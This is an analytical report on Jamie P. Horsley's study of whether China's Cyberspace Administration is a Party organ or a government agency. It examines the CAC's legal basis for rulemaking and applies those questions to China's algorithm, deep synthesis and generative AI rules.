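# Jamie P. Horsley's analysis of the Cyberspace Administration of China as a regulator

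## The 2022 study and the legal terms it depends on

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the Chinese internet, setting and enforcing rules on online content, cybersecurity and personal data. It has come to treat AI systems that recommend or generate content as part of its responsibilities, as the Leiden University scholar Rogier Creemers explained to Kuo (2023) in *In a League of Its Own*. The CAC also serves, under a second name, as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (CCAC), a Communist Party body that Xi Jinping chairs.

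This double identity raises the legal question of whether the CAC is a government agency, bound by administrative law like other Chinese regulators, or a Party organ that uses state powers. The American lawyer Jamie P. Horsley examined this question in *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator*, published in August 2022 by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. A few weeks earlier, the CAC had fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion but withheld the full decision. A company in dispute with an ordinary Chinese regulator can normally appeal within the administration or go to court, but Horsley could not establish whether a company in dispute with the CAC can do either. She studies the institution and does not analyse its rules on AI.

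### Horsley's work on the CAC

Horsley is a senior fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, which she directed for more than a decade, and a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. According to her Brookings profile, her research on China centers on government transparency, public participation in official decisions and accountability mechanisms. Her March 2018 essay, *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party*, dealt with comment periods and public hearings. Her Brookings CV also lists a 2020 explainer on a judicial interpretation that requires government leaders to defend lawsuits in person, and two 2023 commentaries on draft revisions of the law on administrative reconsideration, the procedure for appealing an official decision within the administration instead of in court.

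The tests in the 2022 study come from this work. Horsley checks whether the CAC publishes draft rules and gives the public time to comment, whether it has issued procedures for licensing and punishment, and whether it discloses its structure, its budget and an annual report on information requests. She also checks whether there is any way to appeal against it or sue it. Ordinary Chinese agencies generally do these things, in many cases because a statute or a State Council regulation requires them to, so a regulator that does only some of them is unusual.

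Tests like Horsley's measure legal form. They can show whether people outside the CAC have any legal means of constraining it, but they reveal little about its influence. When Kuo asked Creemers why observers consider the CAC so powerful, he first cited its direct line to the top leadership, then its authority over technical bodies such as the registry for Chinese domain names. Horsley's tests capture neither of these, so passing or failing all of them would not establish how powerful a regulator is.

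In *Party Leadership and Rule of Law in the Xi Jinping Era*, a 2019 Brookings paper, Horsley briefly cited the CAC as a Party-dominated body that issues state rules in its state capacity. The August 2022 study was her first extended treatment of the CAC, and DigiChina presented it as a preview of a forthcoming in-depth report. On 20 November 2022, she published a DigiChina article on the CAC's draft enforcement procedures and a full English translation of the draft.

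Horsley's longest academic treatment of the CAC is a chapter written with Creemers, "The Cyberspace Administration of China: A Portrait". It opens the first part of *The Emergence of China's Smart State* (Creemers, Papagianneas and Knight, 2023), which came out in October 2023 and is now open access. Some references, including her CV, date the book to 2024. The CV, whose newest entry is from July 2024, lists no full-length DigiChina report on the CAC and does not describe the chapter as the report DigiChina had promised.

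Horsley and Creemers's chapter in *The Emergence of China's Smart State* is broader than the 2022 study. According to Zhang's 2024 review of the book for *The China Quarterly*, they describe the CAC's Party and state identities, its work at home and abroad, and its dealings with other central regulators. They attribute its quick rise to resources from the central leadership and to opportunities created by a flood of online content and the need to protect users' data. Zhang knew of no earlier in-depth academic analysis of the CAC. Zhang's one reservation is that the CAC is unlikely to have overtaken the Party's Central Propaganda Department or the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, in practice. That reservation concerns the CAC's rank and influence and does not affect the legal question in the 2022 study.

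### Reading notices, statutes and silences

The CAC has never published an account of how it and the CCAC divide their work, so Horsley had to infer this from Party and State Council notices, the wording of statutes, the CAC's own website and a few court rulings. Much of her evidence consists of small details, such as whether an entry in an official list of government bodies has a bullet point, which of an official's titles comes first in his biography, and whether two offices give the same postal address. Such details can be meaningful in a system where official lists and the order of titles follow rank, but any one of them alone would be weak evidence for a conclusion about law.

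The other half of Horsley's method is to treat missing documents as evidence. Horsley identifies something that administrative agencies must publish or usually do publish, checks whether the CAC has published it, and compares the result with what similar bodies have done. For example, State Council regulations require administrative organs to report each year on open government information, which is their duty to publish information and answer requests for it. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection, which like the CAC has both a Party and a state identity, publishes this report, but the CAC does not. This comparison rules out the explanation that bodies with both identities never report.

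The absence of a published report has several possible explanations. The CAC may regard itself as a Party body and therefore exempt, it may be under the duty to publish and ignore it, or it may report to its superiors and keep the text internal. The public has nothing to read in any of these cases, so the explanation hardly matters for transparency, but it matters a good deal for the CAC's legal status. The DigiChina study records that some of the merged bodies the Party placed under its Central Committee in 2018 have kept publishing annual reports while others have not. Publication therefore seems to depend partly on each body's choice, so a missing report is weak evidence of what the law requires of that body.

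Lawsuits are harder still. Horsley writes that of cases against the CAC, "none at the central level have been located". Courts may have refused to hear any, potential plaintiffs may have thought it pointless or unwise to sue, or a case may exist that no researcher has found. She therefore treats it as unclear whether the CAC can be sued and does not conclude that it is immune.

A Party document that nobody outside can find may very well exist. Horsley's 2019 paper noted that two high-level Party commissions had reportedly approved hundreds of documents by June of that year, and that the Party had published only half of them. Neither commission was the CCAC, for which the proportion may be different. Official secrecy has long hampered foreign scholars of Chinese law. The essay *Law's Relation to Political Power in China* (2019) opens with regret at how it limits its author's comments.

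The method is therefore most reliable when the finding is simply that something has not been published, and least reliable when Horsley has to infer from a lack of published information how the CAC makes decisions or what it has agreed with the CCAC. She mostly respects this distinction, and labels her guesses about shared staff and internal coordination as guesses.

### The Party and the State Council

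The Communist Party runs China's government but is separate from it, with its own charter, Central Committee and system of discipline. The central government is the State Council, which is headed by the premier and includes the ministries and most regulators. The Party leads the state by choosing senior officials, placing Party organisations inside state bodies, and setting policy that ministries and legislators then turn into law. In her 2019 paper, Horsley put Party members at 80 percent of civil servants and 95 percent of leading officials, when they made up roughly 6 percent of citizens.

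Horsley argues that the distinction between Party and state bodies matters despite their overlap, because they owe the public different duties. In *What Is the State of the Chinese State?* (The Diplomat, 2023), she explains that Chinese administrative law requires state bodies to disclose information, take public input when they make rules, and answer for their actions through appeals and lawsuits. She concedes that officials carry out these duties imperfectly. The Party has less demanding transparency rules and hears some challenges internally, but the public cannot hold it to account as they can a state agency.

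For most of the history of the People's Republic, the Party remained formally separate from the state, even while controlling it in practice. Under Xi Jinping it has abandoned much of that separation. In March 2018 the legislature wrote Party leadership into the first article of the constitution, and the Party announced a reorganisation that merged several state bodies with Party counterparts. Horsley worried in 2019 that such mergers could put the resulting bodies outside administrative law, including its due process requirements and judicial review.

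Four years later she was arguing against a stronger version of the same view, held by analysts who thought the Party had absorbed the state. She pointed out in The Diplomat that the 2023 reorganisation moved only one State Council agency directly under the Party, the office for Hong Kong and Macao affairs. The Ministry of Science and Technology became the working office of a new Party commission but remained a State Council ministry, and a new National Data Bureau was also placed under the state. The two positions are compatible because the state apparatus can keep its legal duties while a few bodies sit outside it or on its edge. The ministry's case also shows that serving a Party commission does not by itself take a body out of the government, so the CAC's work for the CCAC cannot establish whether it is a Party or state body. Horsley gives more weight to the 2018 plan, which listed the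 CAC under the Central Committee.

### The ranking of legal norms

A second set of distinctions concerns the legal rank of the texts that Chinese authorities issue. English translations use "regulations", "rules", "provisions" and "measures" loosely, and readers can seldom tell a text's rank from its title. The ranking comes mainly from the Legislation Law, which the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted in 2000 and last amended in March 2023. The table below follows the English text in China Daily's *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023) for all but the lowest rank, which that law does not govern. It omits provincial and city regulations and rules.

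| Norm | Who issues it | Rank and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Below the constitution only. Some matters, such as crimes and their punishment, require a law |
| State Council regulation | The State Council | Below laws, above all rules |
| Departmental rule | Ministries, other State Council bodies with administrative functions, and bodies that a law names | Binding, but must implement a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order |
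| Regulatory document | Government authorities at any level | Below all of these |

A regulator does most of its important work through departmental rules, which bind the public. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a department may not use a rule to reduce people's rights, add to their obligations or enlarge its own powers unless it has grounds in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. Two departments whose responsibilities overlap must issue a rule jointly or ask the State Council for a regulation. The State Council can also change or annul a departmental rule that it finds inappropriate.

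The entry for "bodies that a law names" comes from the 2023 amendment. When Horsley wrote in August 2022, the Legislation Law let only ministries and other State Council agencies make departmental rules. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) gives the State Cryptography Administration, a Party entity with only a nominal state identity, as an example of a body that the new wording covers. On that site's reading, the amendment lets the legislature openly create further rulemaking bodies and subjects them to the Legislation Law's requirements for making rules.

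Regulatory documents are the opinions, notices and circulars that Chinese officials issue, and conservative estimates put their number in the millions. Horsley's two descriptions of their legal force are hard to reconcile. In the 2022 study, she wrote that such documents are not legally enforceable when an administrative agency issues them. In *China’s Central Government Seeks to Rein in Regulatory Documents*, published in The Regulatory Review in May 2019, she called them "generally binding", in line with the State Council's own definition. The restrictions she reports in the 2019 article partly reconcile the two. A regulatory document may not create a licence or a penalty, or add to anyone's obligations, without a basis in higher law. A person who challenges an official act in court can also ask the judges to review the document behind it. Officials therefore seem to expect compliance with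 these documents but to need more than a document alone to impose a penalty.

Intraparty regulations are outside this hierarchy. The Party makes them under its own rulemaking provisions, with its charter as the most fundamental, and checks them through its own filing and review system, parallel to the legislature's system for state norms. They traditionally bind only Party members, but Horsley showed in 2019 that their reach has grown under Xi. The Party now often issues them jointly with the State Council on matters that state law used to cover, such as environmental protection and statistical fraud. These joint documents count as intraparty regulations, so the public participation and transparency requirements for state legislation do not apply, even when the documents affect people outside the Party.

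## Whether the CAC is a government agency or a Party body

Horsley concludes that the CAC is formally a Party institution, even when it uses powers the state has given it. She bases this on its history, a 2018 State Council notice, the wording of statutes and its leaders' titles. She also lists evidence for the opposite view. Chinese authorities have put forward a principle under which the CAC could belong to the Party and still owe the public the duties of a government agency.

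### From propaganda sub-office to Party institution

The CAC began within the propaganda system. In May 2011 the State Council's General Office created the State Internet Information Office to unify the work of the many agencies that policed websites and online news. The CAC still uses that office's Chinese name. The office was part of the State Council Information Office, which was the government name for the Party's External Propaganda Office. According to the DigiChina study, its first director also ran the parent office and was a vice director of the Central Propaganda Department.

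Smith and Logan, two Australian-based researchers writing for the Lowy Institute in 2018, see the CAC as a response to bureaucratic rivalry. More than 20 agencies, including the State Tobacco Monopoly Bureau, had played some part in running the Chinese internet since 1994.

In February 2014 the Party set up a leading group for cybersecurity, chaired by Xi. Leading groups bring together senior officials from agencies that would otherwise compete. The State Internet Information Office merged with the leading group's office, and a senior propaganda official headed both. That August the State Council authorised the reorganised body to manage online content and enforce the rules governing it. Its Chinese name stayed the same, but in English it became the Cyberspace Administration of China.

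The Party's reorganisation of March 2018 turned the leading group into a commission, the CCAC. According to a translation of the *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies* by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the CCAC Office also gained a technical centre for network security from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The ministry still coordinated the construction of telecommunications networks. A day after the Party announced the reorganisation, the State Council issued a companion notice on its own structure, and this notice is the most important document in Horsley's argument.

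### The argument that it is a Party organ

The notice lists the State Council's components in bullets. The CAC appears under the heading for State Council offices, but without a bullet. The text describes it as "a single institution with two nameplates" and places it among the institutions directly under the Central Committee. Horsley takes this to mean that the CAC is not part of the State Council system. This is her strongest premise, because the State Council itself explains where the CAC belongs, and the missing bullet is consistent with that explanation. But the CAC's place in an official list does not by itself determine which laws bind it.

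Her second premise is that the statutes that give the CAC its powers name it beside "State Council departments". Horsley reasons that the legislators would have written "other State Council departments" if they had regarded the CAC as one of them. Draft regulations from 2021 similarly distinguish it from "departments in charge" and "regulatory departments". The inference is reasonable but rather weak, because the statutory term for the CAC and its branches, "state cybersecurity and information departments", sounds like it describes government bodies, and the drafters may have named the CAC separately because it coordinates the others.

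Horsley also points to the order in which the CAC's website and the Chinese media list the titles of its director, Zhuang Rongwen: deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department, then director of the CCAC Office, and last, director of the CAC. He still held all three posts in December 2026, and *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (2026), his article on governing the online environment for the Party journal Qiushi, lists them in the same order. The order shows which posts rank higher, but it is weaker evidence of the CAC's legal status, since the head of an ordinary agency who also held a senior Party post might well list his titles in the same order.

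Horsley concludes from these premises that the CAC "would appear to not formally be an administrative agency", the kind of body that administrative law binds. Elsewhere in the study she drops the qualification, writing that the nameplate formula and the listing under the Central Committee "clarify its place as part of the CCP bureaucracy" and, in her last paragraph, calling the CAC "a political and party, not administrative, organ". Yet she also writes that its legal status depends on whether it acts independently of its Party identity when it uses its state name, which outsiders can hardly establish. The 2018 notice is good evidence for her unqualified claim about the CAC's place in the bureaucracy, but the evidence supports only a tentative conclusion about its legal status.

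### Signs of a state agency

Horsley acknowledges several facts that count against her conclusion. One is that the CAC uses its state name when it represents China in meetings with foreign partners on subjects such as privacy and data governance. She gives this little weight because Party bodies can also have "state" or "national" in their names. The Central National Security Commission, for example, is a Party body with no state counterpart.

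The State Council also appoints the CAC's leaders, but only after the Party has announced their Party posts. *New head for cyberspace watchdog* (Cao, 2018) reported on 1 August 2018 that Zhuang had become head of the CCAC Office. The State Council appointed him CAC director on 21 August (Xinhua, *State Council appoints, removes officials*, 2018). On 20 September 2026, the State Council named Zhang Yongjun a deputy director of the CAC, replacing Niu Yibing, in the same announcement as several vice ministers (Xinhua, *China's State Council appoints, removes officials*, 2026).

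These appointments are weaker evidence of state status because the State Council does not make them only for state bodies. In November 2025 it also chose a new director for the state secrets administration, as Caixin's *China Appoints Legal Scholar to Lead State Secrets Agency* (2025) reported, and that body also has a Party identity.

The CAC's procedures are a better argument that it is a government agency. It publishes draft rules for comment, issues fines in its state name and often writes rules with other regulators. One example is its interim measures on generative AI (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023), which postdate Horsley's study. A CAC office meeting adopted the measures, six State Council bodies agreed to them, and Zhuang signed the order as CAC director alongside the heads of those bodies. The order does not mention the CCAC. These procedures show that the CAC can work as an ordinary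 regulator does, but not that the law requires it to.

The CAC's formal position does not seem to have changed since Horsley wrote. NPC Observer's chart *State Council aka Central People's Government* (December 2023) reflects that year's reorganisation and still equates the CAC with the CCAC Office. In December 2026, the footer of the CAC's website still put the Party name before the state name.

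### Two nameplates and joint offices

China combines Party and state bodies in several ways that English descriptions tend not to distinguish. The 2018 plan created the State Supervision Commission, an anti-corruption body that works jointly with the Party's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection. In this "joint" arrangement (合署办公), two separate organs share one staff. The National People's Congress creates and supervises the State Supervision Commission. The commission has also acquired its own category of legislation, which Horsley mentions as a possible precedent for the CAC.

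The CAC, by contrast, is one organ with two names. The plan, in CSIS's translation, applies the same formula to the Central Party School, which is also the National Academy of Governance. This supports Horsley's reading, because the CAC's state name does not refer to a second, state organ that could answer separately to the State Council or the legislature. She notes the difference between the two arrangements in a parenthesis, but elsewhere in the study uses "joint party-state entities" for merged bodies in general.

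In a third arrangement, a Party department absorbs an agency and keeps the agency's name for external use, as the Central Propaganda Department did with the National Press and Publication Administration in 2018. NPC Observer's chart describes the press administration's functions as "performed by" the department but the CAC as the "same as" the CCAC Office. Press administration is one of many tasks in a large Party department, so it should be fairly easy to treat separately. The CAC as a whole, however, has both a Party and a state identity, and its published structure does not separate Party work from state work.

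### Treating a body according to its function

One way around the problem is to classify a merged body by what it is doing at the time, whatever its place in the official lists. The State Council took this approach in an instruction to the Central Propaganda Department after the 2018 restructuring. A merged body that independently performs administrative functions under a statute and in its own name should in principle count as an administrative organ, and the disclosure rules should cover the information it produces in that work. Some scholars agree, and Horsley writes that the principle is gaining traction. On this view, the CAC could be a Party institution and still have to follow administrative law when it fines a company.

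The State Council disclosure office's *关于机构改革后政府信息公开申请办理问题的解释* (2019), a February 2019 letter to Guangdong province, contains a simpler test for Party bodies that take over powers from a government agency. A Party body that has also taken a government name handles disclosure in that name and under the government's rules, while one without such a name follows the Party's own disclosure rules. The office consulted the Supreme People's Court and the Ministry of Justice, among others, before replying. The CAC has a government name, so the government's disclosure rules seem to apply to it. However, it received its main regulatory powers from the State Council and the legislature, so it is uncertain whether the letter covers it.

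Both tests leave hard cases. The principle applies to bodies that act "independently", but the rules on cybersecurity review, the national-security examination that DiDi went through, have the CCAC, a Party commission, lead the process and take part in final approval. If the CCAC has approved a decision, it is doubtful that the CAC made it independently, even if the CAC announces it in its state name. Documents that carry both Party and government names are also difficult, because the Supreme People's Court held in 2018 that they are generally Party information, which the government's disclosure rules do not cover.

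The requirement of a statutory function can also leave a company with the least protection when it most needs it. Horsley doubts that the CAC had legal authority to require a review of DiDi's foreign listing, although the review was in line with recent Party policy. If the CAC acted without a statutory basis, a strict reading of the principle would not cover its action. A court could avoid this by asking whether the CAC claimed to be using state power. However, courts in Harbin and Shanghai have treated its local counterparts differently.

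Some of the CAC's routine work is just as hard to classify. In his 2026 article, Zhuang uses "we" when describing both more than 100 major online propaganda themes a year and measures against online abuse. He reports that clean-up campaigns removed 828 million items of "illegal and harmful" information and dealt with 170 million accounts between 2021 and 2025. These figures do not separate the removal of illegal posts, which is law enforcement, from the removal of harmful but legal posts, which is closer to propaganda work.

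### What is unknown about the commission

How independently the CAC acts depends largely on the CCAC, a commission about which very little is public. Creemers told Kuo that it brings together the heads of the important Party and state bodies in digital policy, including the central bank and the military. Horsley could not find a list of its members, but she found a CAC report on a June 2022 meeting that named some 30 members of the CCAC and a second Party commission, without identifying each person's commission.

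She also writes that nobody has reported a meeting of the CCAC. Cao's 2018 article says officials announced Zhuang's appointment at "a meeting of the commission", but this was probably a staff meeting of the office, because the article also calls the office's outgoing head the head of the commission.

It is uncertain even who chairs the CCAC. An official report from April 2018 named Xi as chair, with Premier Li Keqiang and the ideologist Wang Huning as vice chairs. In March 2024, the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping's chief of staff is China's new internet tsar, sources say* cited three official sources who said Xi had handed the post to Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee. One source dated the change to the first half of 2023. The Party had not announced it, although Cai was the most senior official at a national cybersecurity meeting in July 2023 that CCAC members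 attended. Creemers still named Xi as chair in November 2023. The newspaper added that Cai would answer to Xi, so the CAC would remain close to the top leadership either way.

The effect on the CAC's daily work is harder to judge. A source in Beijing told the South China Morning Post that most of the commission's work is spreading the Party's messages on internet platforms. If so, the commission may take little interest in routine licensing or privacy cases, though an anonymous remark is weak evidence for that.

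### How unusual the CAC's power is

Horsley describes the CAC as a "supra-ministerial regulator" whose powers seem "uniquely broad" compared with those of other merged bodies. In 2023, Creemers went further, calling it "arguably in a league of its own". He attributed its influence partly to its Party identity, which gives it more political weight than a ministry, and partly to its control over online content and personal data. The CAC also oversees an investment fund that takes "golden shares", small stakes with special rights, in major digital companies.

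The CAC has not always gotten its way, despite its Party status. In the same interview, Creemers described years of conflict with the Ministry of Public Security over data protection, during which few regulations passed. He also said that in international diplomacy the CAC has mainly supported the Foreign Ministry since the downfall of its first director, Lu Wei. Smith and Logan report that the early CAC struggled to rein in better-resourced agencies, which delayed implementation of the Cybersecurity Law.

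Zhang credits Horsley and Creemers's chapter with explaining how the CAC escaped the lack of authority that earlier scholars had found in new Chinese regulators. Zhang adds, without giving evidence, that the CAC has probably not overtaken the Central Propaganda Department or the state planning commission. Zhuang's position provides some evidence for the first comparison, because the CAC's director is junior to the head of the Propaganda Department. Zhuang is one of the department's deputy heads. In July 2023 its head was Li Shulei, a Politburo member, who gave the summary speech at the national cybersecurity meeting, according to China Daily (2023). Creemers is quoted in Kuo's interview as saying, mistakenly, that CAC directors automatically head the department.

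The planning commission gained responsibilities in 2023, when the leadership placed the new National Data Bureau under it. In The Diplomat, Horsley considered the choice of a state body notable, given how much the leadership values data as a national resource. She contrasted it with the CAC's place under the Central Committee. The bureau was to take over some of the CAC's functions, and its first director had been a CAC vice director for two years. The division of work between the two bodies was still unclear when Horsley wrote.

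Horsley also cites the securities regulator, which the same reorganisation promoted to a body directly under the State Council, as evidence that the state apparatus endures. The leadership was evidently willing to leave important regulatory work with state agencies, so working in a sensitive field does not by itself explain the CAC's Party status. The CAC remained a significant regulator after the new bureau was created, since Horsley still describes it as overseeing online data security, personal information and cross-border data flows.

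## What gives the CAC power to make rules, including its AI rules

However much political weight a Chinese regulator has, it needs a basis in a law or an act of the State Council to make rules that bind the public. The CAC, which sits outside the State Council, relies on a 2014 State Council authorisation and on what Horsley calls the Three Laws: the Cybersecurity Law (2016), the Data Security Law (2021) and the Personal Information Protection Law (2021).

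### From online content to data and privacy

According to the DigiChina study, the CAC has cited the 2014 authorisation as the legal basis for some of its rules and penalties. The authorisation is a suitable basis for rules about what people may publish online, but the CAC's work soon went well beyond that.

The Cybersecurity Law made the CAC and its local branches responsible for planning and coordinating cybersecurity work among agencies with overlapping jurisdiction. This work covered standards and certification for critical network equipment, and security reviews, including reviews of important or personal data leaving the country. The Data Security Law made the CAC responsible for coordinating online data security and authorised it to regulate exports of important data together with State Council departments. The Personal Information Protection Law then made the CAC responsible for planning,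 coordinating and supervising privacy protection as a whole, and confirmed its authority over personal information sent abroad.

Most of these powers let the CAC bring other agencies together and divide up the work, while each agency keeps its own power to write and enforce rules. Rulemaking power goes further, allowing a regulator to issue rules in its own name that companies must obey. Horsley finds that the CAC's direct rulemaking powers "remain unclear" except on online content and cross-border data. She does not explain these exceptions, but the reason seems to be that the State Council or the legislature gave the CAC these two subjects to regulate, whereas elsewhere it mostly gave the CAC other agencies to coordinate.

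The Data Security Law requires the CAC to share even its power over data exports with State Council departments. The CAC nevertheless acted alone in October 2021 when it issued its draft on security assessments for outbound data, citing all of the Three Laws. It was more careful a month later, when it published draft regulations to implement those laws. It said that the State Council's 2021 legislative plan had assigned it to lead the drafting and that it had worked with other departments, which it did not name. The difference is probably due partly to rank, since the later draft was meant to become a State Council regulation, which the CAC can write but cannot issue.

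The Cryptography Law grants rulemaking power unambiguously. Article 42 directs the state cryptography authority to make rules on cryptography in accordance with laws and State Council regulations. The State Cryptography Administration, which is also a Party body with a state name, quoted this article when it explained a draft rulemaking procedure in October 2021. The final procedure, in force since February 2022, requires the administration to obtain a Party leading group's consent before making rules on major matters, and the group's approval before publishing important ones.

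The CAC has published no such procedure. Horsley notes that it also does not publish an annual rulemaking agenda, although State Council regulations call for one. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the CAC needs the CCAC to approve its rules, as the cryptography administration needs its leading group to. The cryptography administration's case also shows that a Party body can put such an arrangement in writing.

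### Departmental rules from a body outside the State Council

According to its website, the CAC has issued departmental rules under its state name since 2017. This was odd when Horsley wrote, because only State Council agencies could then issue such rules, and the CAC appeared not to be one. Chinese legislation usually refers to laws, administrative regulations (her term for State Council regulations) and departmental rules, but the Personal Information Protection Law and the draft data regulations refer to "CAC provisions" in place of departmental rules. This suggested to her that the CAC's texts might not be departmental rules at all.

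Horsley suggests several other ways to classify the CAC's rules, without choosing between them. They could eventually become a separate category of legislation, as the State Supervision Commission's regulations did. They could also be regulatory documents or intraparty regulations, since the CAC issues documents under both its state and Party names.

The CAC's rules seem least likely to be intraparty regulations, because they cite state laws, impose duties on companies, and often carry the signatures of ministers. They also don't look like regulatory documents, which the CAC issues in a different form. For example, DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) of the September 2021 guiding opinions on algorithms, a regulatory document, opens with a notice from nine agencies to provincial offices, including the propaganda departments of local Party committees. The binding provisions on algorithms, which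 followed in December, took the form of an order signed by the heads of the issuing bodies. They also provide for fines, which a regulatory document may not create without a basis in higher law.

The new-category explanation is less plausible now than it was in 2022. NPC Observer reports that in March 2023 the legislature wrote the State Supervision Commission's power to issue supervision regulations into the Legislation Law. Its detailed account of the amendments includes no similar provision for the CAC.

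The phrase that puzzled Horsley also has a simpler reading. The Chinese word for "provisions", 规定, can be a verb, so the phrase may only mean "where laws, administrative regulations or the CAC so provide". If so, the drafters were naming the body that may decide the matter, and the phrase has no bearing on the legal rank of the CAC's texts.

### The puzzle after 2023

It is uncertain whether the CAC is one of the "bodies prescribed by law" that the 2023 amendment allowed to make departmental rules. Article 91 of the Legislation Law does not name it, and NPC Observer's example, the State Cryptography Administration, has an explicit grant of rulemaking power in its own statute. If a body needs such a grant, the CAC has a good claim only for data exports, which a statute authorises it to regulate. If a body needs only regulatory duties under some law, the CAC easily qualifies, because each of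 the Three Laws gives it some. The 2014 authorisation does not support the CAC's claim on either reading, because it came from the State Council and is not a law.

A draft revision of the State Council's regulation on the filing of rules, *法规规章备案条例（修订草案征求意见稿）*, gives a little support to the CAC. It repeats the new list of rulemaking bodies and then refers to all of them as "State Council departments" for short. A body could therefore count as a State Council department for rulemaking without being part of the State Council in any other sense. This slightly weakens Horsley's inference from statutes that name the CAC beside "State Council departments", because the term evidently varies in scope between texts.

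Better evidence comes from the State Council's white paper on internet law, published in English as China Daily's *China's Law-Based Cyberspace Governance in the New Era* (2023). It sorts Chinese internet legislation by rank and places the algorithm provisions, which the CAC issued with three ministries and agencies, under "Departmental Rule". The same heading includes rules that the CAC issued alone, such as those on children's personal information and on online content. The white paper has no legal force, so it cannot itself give the CAC the power to make rules, but it shows that the central government regards the CAC's rules as departmental rules even when no ministry has signed them.

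This classification would make the CAC's rules subject to government review, at least on paper, even though the CAC is an institution of the Central Committee. Under the Legislation Law, in China Daily's translation, departments must file their rules within 30 days with the State Council, which can change or annul them.

The draft data regulations became a State Council regulation in 2024, so their legal rank no longer depends on what kind of body the CAC is. The puzzle over "CAC provisions" remains whatever the regulation's final wording, because the phrase also appears in the Personal Information Protection Law.

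### Three AI rules

This report, not Horsley, applies her questions to the CAC's AI rules. The table compares three of these rules, using the official texts of the algorithm recommendation provisions (*互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定*, 2021), the deep synthesis provisions (*互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*, 2022) and the interim measures on generative AI. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulatory term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound or video, including deepfakes.

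| | Algorithm recommendation | Deep synthesis | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by the CAC with | Ministries of Industry and Information Technology and of Public Security; market regulator | Ministries of Industry and Information Technology and of Public Security | Both of these ministries; state planning commission; ministries of education and of science and technology; broadcasting regulator |
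| Basis cited | The Three Laws; State Council measures on internet information services | The same | The Three Laws; Science and Technology Progress Law |
| Draft published | 27 August 2021 | 28 January 2022 | 11 April 2023 |
| Signed | 31 December 2021 | 25 November 2022 | 10 July 2023 |
| In force | 1 March 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 15 August 2023 |
| Main duty | Register algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people; let users switch recommendations off | Label synthetic content that could mislead the public | Take legal responsibility for output as a producer of online content; use lawfully sourced training data |

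None of the three AI rules cites the 2014 authorisation. The CAC relies on statutes instead, and for the first two rules also on a State Council regulation about internet services. The opening articles list these laws but do not match each duty to a provision that supports it, so a company cannot tell from the text which law lets the CAC require it to register an algorithm. The same gap affects the deep synthesis provisions and the generative AI measures, which both require registration under the algorithm provisions.

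The wording that Horsley noticed in the statutes recurs in the first two rules. Article 3 of each gives "overall coordination" to the CAC and then assigns supervision to the "State Council" departments for telecommunications, policing and other areas, which suggests that the CAC is not one of them. The generative AI measures instead name the cyberspace authorities in one list with the other departments, and the government's website files the first two rules under documents of State Council departments. The terminology is too inconsistent to settle the CAC's status.

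#### Consultation and joint issuance

The CAC published a draft of each rule for comment. It set a deadline of 26 September 2021 for comments on the algorithm draft, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2021). This gave the public the 30 days that Chinese agencies must normally allow. Horsley found that the CAC often keeps to this period but sometimes allows less. It usually collects comments both directly and through the Ministry of Justice's central platform.

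The drafts changed considerably before the CAC and its partners issued them. Graham Webster's notes to DigiChina's *Translation* (2022) of the final algorithm provisions list new articles against fake news and monopolistic behaviour, and new protections for the elderly. The final version also dropped a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags". Webster thinks the article on monopolies probably reflects the role of the market regulator, which had joined as an issuer.

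The generative AI draft changed even more. It would have required providers to ensure that their training data and their systems' output were true and accurate. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, thought this might be impossible for chatbots. His *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) describes a lively debate about the draft among Chinese scholars, companies and policymakers. The final version requires only "effective measures" to improve the quality of the data and the accuracy of the output, and it exempts organisations that do not offer their systems to the public in China. Public comments may have led to these changes, but so may lobbying or objections from other ministries.

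The legal basis also changed. A side-by-side comparison by Cai Peng (2023) of the law firm Zhong Lun shows that the draft cited only the Three Laws. The final version added the Science and Technology Progress Law, and the Ministry of Science and Technology, which had signed neither of the earlier rules, joined as an issuer. The two additions are probably connected, since the measures regulate how companies train models, which has more to do with research than with online content.

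Issuing rules jointly with ministries removes much of the practical doubt about the CAC's powers. Those ministries can certainly make departmental rules, so a company would have a weak case arguing that a joint rule was void merely because the CAC is a Party body. Joint issuance also satisfies the Legislation Law, which requires a joint rule where the responsibilities of several departments overlap.

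Issuing a rule jointly with other ministries does not show that the CAC could have issued it alone. A ministry can make rules only within its own field, and some duties seem to fall outside the fields of all the ministries that signed. For example, the deep synthesis provisions require providers to keep to the "correct political direction", which seems outside the telecommunications ministry's field. That duty probably rests on the CAC's own authority, which is clearest for online content. Duties that concern neither content nor data exports, such as the rules on labelling training data for generative AI, depend more on the other signatories or on a broad reading of the Three Laws.

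The signatures also don't show who decided what. All three orders record only that the CAC adopted the rule and the other bodies agreed to it. Cao Shumin of the broadcasting regulator, who signed in 2023, had become a deputy director of the CAC only in January 2022.

### Sheehan's account of the CAC's lead

Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, describes the CAC as the clear leader in the first wave of Chinese AI regulation. By his account, the CAC brings issues to the Party's highest decision-making bodies, such as the Central Committee, and writes the draft once they have approved the subject. It often uses experts from institutes attached to other ministries. It brings in other agencies as co-signatories only when the draft becomes final. Signing gives them a stake in the rule and makes enforcement easier. Sheehan confirms that the CAC issued the algorithm and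 deep synthesis drafts alone.

If Sheehan is right, the CAC's mandate to regulate AI came first from the Party, and the Three Laws then served as its legal basis. A Central Committee document of December 2020 was the first Party policy document to call specifically for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and the CAC published its draft algorithm rules eight months later. But the top leadership does not seem to have dictated the content. Sheehan finds no sign that Xi managed these rules closely, and he traces many provisions to academics, journalists and think tanks.

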